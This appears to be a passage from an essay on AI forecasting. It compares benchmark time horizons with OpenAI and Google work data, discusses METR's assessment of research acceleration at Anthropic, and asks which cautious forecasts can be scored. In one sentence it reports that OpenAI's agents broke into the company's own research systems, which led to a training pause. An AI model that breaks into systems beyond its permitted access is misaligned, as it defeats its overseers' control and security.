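The most serious evidence against the bold forecasters concerns the gap between how AI performs on tests and how it performs at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls to 80%, first from benchmarks and then from records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google.

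For the benchmark estimates, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Among the models METR has tested, a rise of about five points has gone with a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a newer model's score gives a rough horizon for it. For the company figures, he looks for the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He raises OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. This gives the 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google mentioned earlier. The benchmark estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, at about nine hours and six hours. By the same measure, he says, *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high.

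The company data has weaknesses of its own. OpenAI said in its September report that it had left out cases with an unclear outcome, that an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the human time for each task was an estimate. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. Google has published data for only one period, which isn't enough to show a trend.

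OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table applies the curve METR uses for its own horizons to two groups of tasks, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

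The last figure agrees with Naam's, although calculating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. But he also argues that AI's performance on real work is improving far more slowly than the forecasts predicted, and this argument depends heavily on his choice of an 80% success rate. In seven months, the horizon grew by about a quarter at 80% but 2.6-fold at 50%. The growth at 50% amounts to a doubling every five months, which is not much slower than METR's three to four months.

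An 80% horizon is sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. If one request in four were impossible for any agent, success could never reach 80%, even on one-minute tasks. Naam's adjustment is meant to deal with this, but no adjustment makes all work equally suitable for AI. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Employers need reliability, so it is fair for Naam to use the stricter standard, but the slow growth at 80% isn't good evidence that AI's abilities in general are growing slowly.

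Part of the gap may come from whose time each side counts. METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist in the exact subject might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for one of its own researchers, a ten-hour task on METR's scale might be a one-hour task on OpenAI's. Naam acknowledges this but points out that the gaps are well over tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves gaps of only three- to fourfold, or about two doublings. At a four-month doubling time, AI would close a gap of that size in eight months, and the full 33-fold gap in 20.

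How far the gap should lower a forecast also depends on the forecaster's threshold. *AI 2027* used METR's scale and said that real work might be much harder. Kokotajlo used the same scale when he guessed that an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of a year. If he set the bar that high partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, a critic who lowers the forecast for the same reason is counting one doubt twice. If he didn't, Naam's figures are a good reason to expect an Automated Coder a year or two later.

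Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who extrapolated very short timelines from METR's results and other benchmarks. The chart does count against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that AI can take over today.

A smaller study supports Naam on the hardest part of the work. In August 2026 AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* described a test built on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers gave agents the papers' main questions, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both. Some of the agents' research directions impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. When their own automated reviews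 found problems, they mostly added caveats.

These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But the failures were in judgment. OpenAI's researchers also say their agents lack judgment, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would need a great deal of it.

### Growth and jobs

Hanania accepts that people in the AI industry were clearly right to predict that AI would get much better very fast. He separates this from their prediction that AI would transform the world, about which he asks, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" He finds the absence of both more puzzling as AI improves.

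Todd agrees that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but points out that most forecasters, himself included, hadn't expected one by now. The lack of disruption is therefore evidence against predictions that AI would have upended the economy by 2026, but it is little evidence about a forecast for 2029. An industry with $100 billion in annual revenue is less than a thousandth of the world economy, so it could double several times before it became obvious in national statistics.

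But Hanania has identified the part of the bold view with the weakest record. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, while the successful forecasts were nearly all about test scores, time horizons and the revenue of a few companies. Forecasters who did well on those have shown that they understand how quickly AI improves. There are hardly any results yet on whether they also understand how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will change. Those who expect a transformation could make their view testable by forecasting productivity or employment for each of the next few years.

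### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The biggest recent change in forecasts came from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with staff.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Those who reached it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. AI still helped mostly by assisting people rather than by doing research alone.

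Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls they said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity isn't the company's. The two figures can both be right. Suppose AI makes a fraction $f$ of all the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. Research as a whole then doubles in speed if

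$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/12} = 2$

which gives an $f$ of about 55%. The other 45% of the work would be holding the company back, and making AI faster still at the first part would add very little.

The assessment surprised many forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

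The main complaint is about Anthropic's redactions, which stop outsiders from checking the result. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to cut anything in it. METR's only recourse was to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible, and Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

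Critics also question METR's independence, since it needs Anthropic's permission to investigate the company. Mother Jones reports that one of the assessment's writers received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down, and that METR has since tightened its rules on such conflicts. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, and it has a record of criticising Anthropic. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. After the latest assessment, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. There is good reason to believe that METR reported its view honestly, but it is harder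 to judge whether that view is correct, since METR itself found the evidence difficult to interpret.

OpenAI's data gives a partial check and shows much less acceleration. OpenAI reports a pace of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster. By Naam's rule of thumb, that would shorten the doubling time of the 80% horizon from 4.3 months to 3.7.

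Several explanations could reconcile this with a doubling at Anthropic. Naam says that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains a lot of the gain. That seems to conflict with METR's confidence that training compute wasn't the cause, though a company can spend more in other ways. OpenAI may also have had an unusually slow summer. After its agents broke into its own research systems in July, it paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks and then restricted work on them. None of these explanations is certain, but together they are a reason to be careful about applying Anthropic's figure to the whole field.

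The AI Futures Project gave the assessment great weight. Its forecasters calculated that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although overall progress had been behind the scenario in August. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had put the chance of benchmark trends speeding up as they did at only about 4%. Eli Lifland moved his median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

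Mowshowitz thinks the dates were right to move but that people should have moved them earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. A rule of probability supports part of this complaint. If $P_{\text{now}}$ is someone's credence today and $P_{\text{later}}$ is their credence after the next piece of evidence, then

$E[P_{\text{later}}] = P_{\text{now}}$

A person who expects the next report to raise their estimate should therefore raise it today. One large revision doesn't break this rule, because surprises happen. A long series of revisions in the same direction would suggest that someone was reacting too slowly each time. Cotra's other title for her February post was *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Kokotajlo's record looks different, since he moved his dates later and then wrote in November that the intelligence explosion would come in 2027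 "after all".

### Which doubts can be scored

The superforecasters who gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance have a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. Someone who said in 2022 that AI might not win gold has no score, although they may have thought a win just as unlikely. Any list of failed cautious forecasts will therefore leave out people who only hedged. This is unfair to the superforecasters, whose error others could measure and learn from.

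A definite doubt can be proved wrong even if it doesn't include a number. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", and a year later it had come true. If Marcus had replied that it might not happen, nothing AI did in 2026 would have counted against him.

Definite doubts can also prove right, as β-redex's did. Ge and colleagues' prediction of an inflection point has already failed. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, which will not be settled for another year, though it also said that even the recent pace implied a median of about three years to AGI. If growth does slow, that prediction will deserve much more credit than all the claims made in 2026 that growth might slow.

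The errors so far are a reason to suspect that the next cautious forecast of a benchmark score is too low, but they are weaker evidence about anything else. The tournament's organisers looked for a link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, and found correlations close to zero. Forecasters also cannot simply keep adding a correction for past mistakes, because other people are correcting too. Todd and Cotra both knew that they had been too cautious before, and Todd's revenue forecast and Cotra's forecast of 100 hours may both turn out slightly too high.

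The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by nine to one, but if it doesn't, the ratio will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to one. Four more years without AGI would therefore be very weak evidence that the more cautious group was right.
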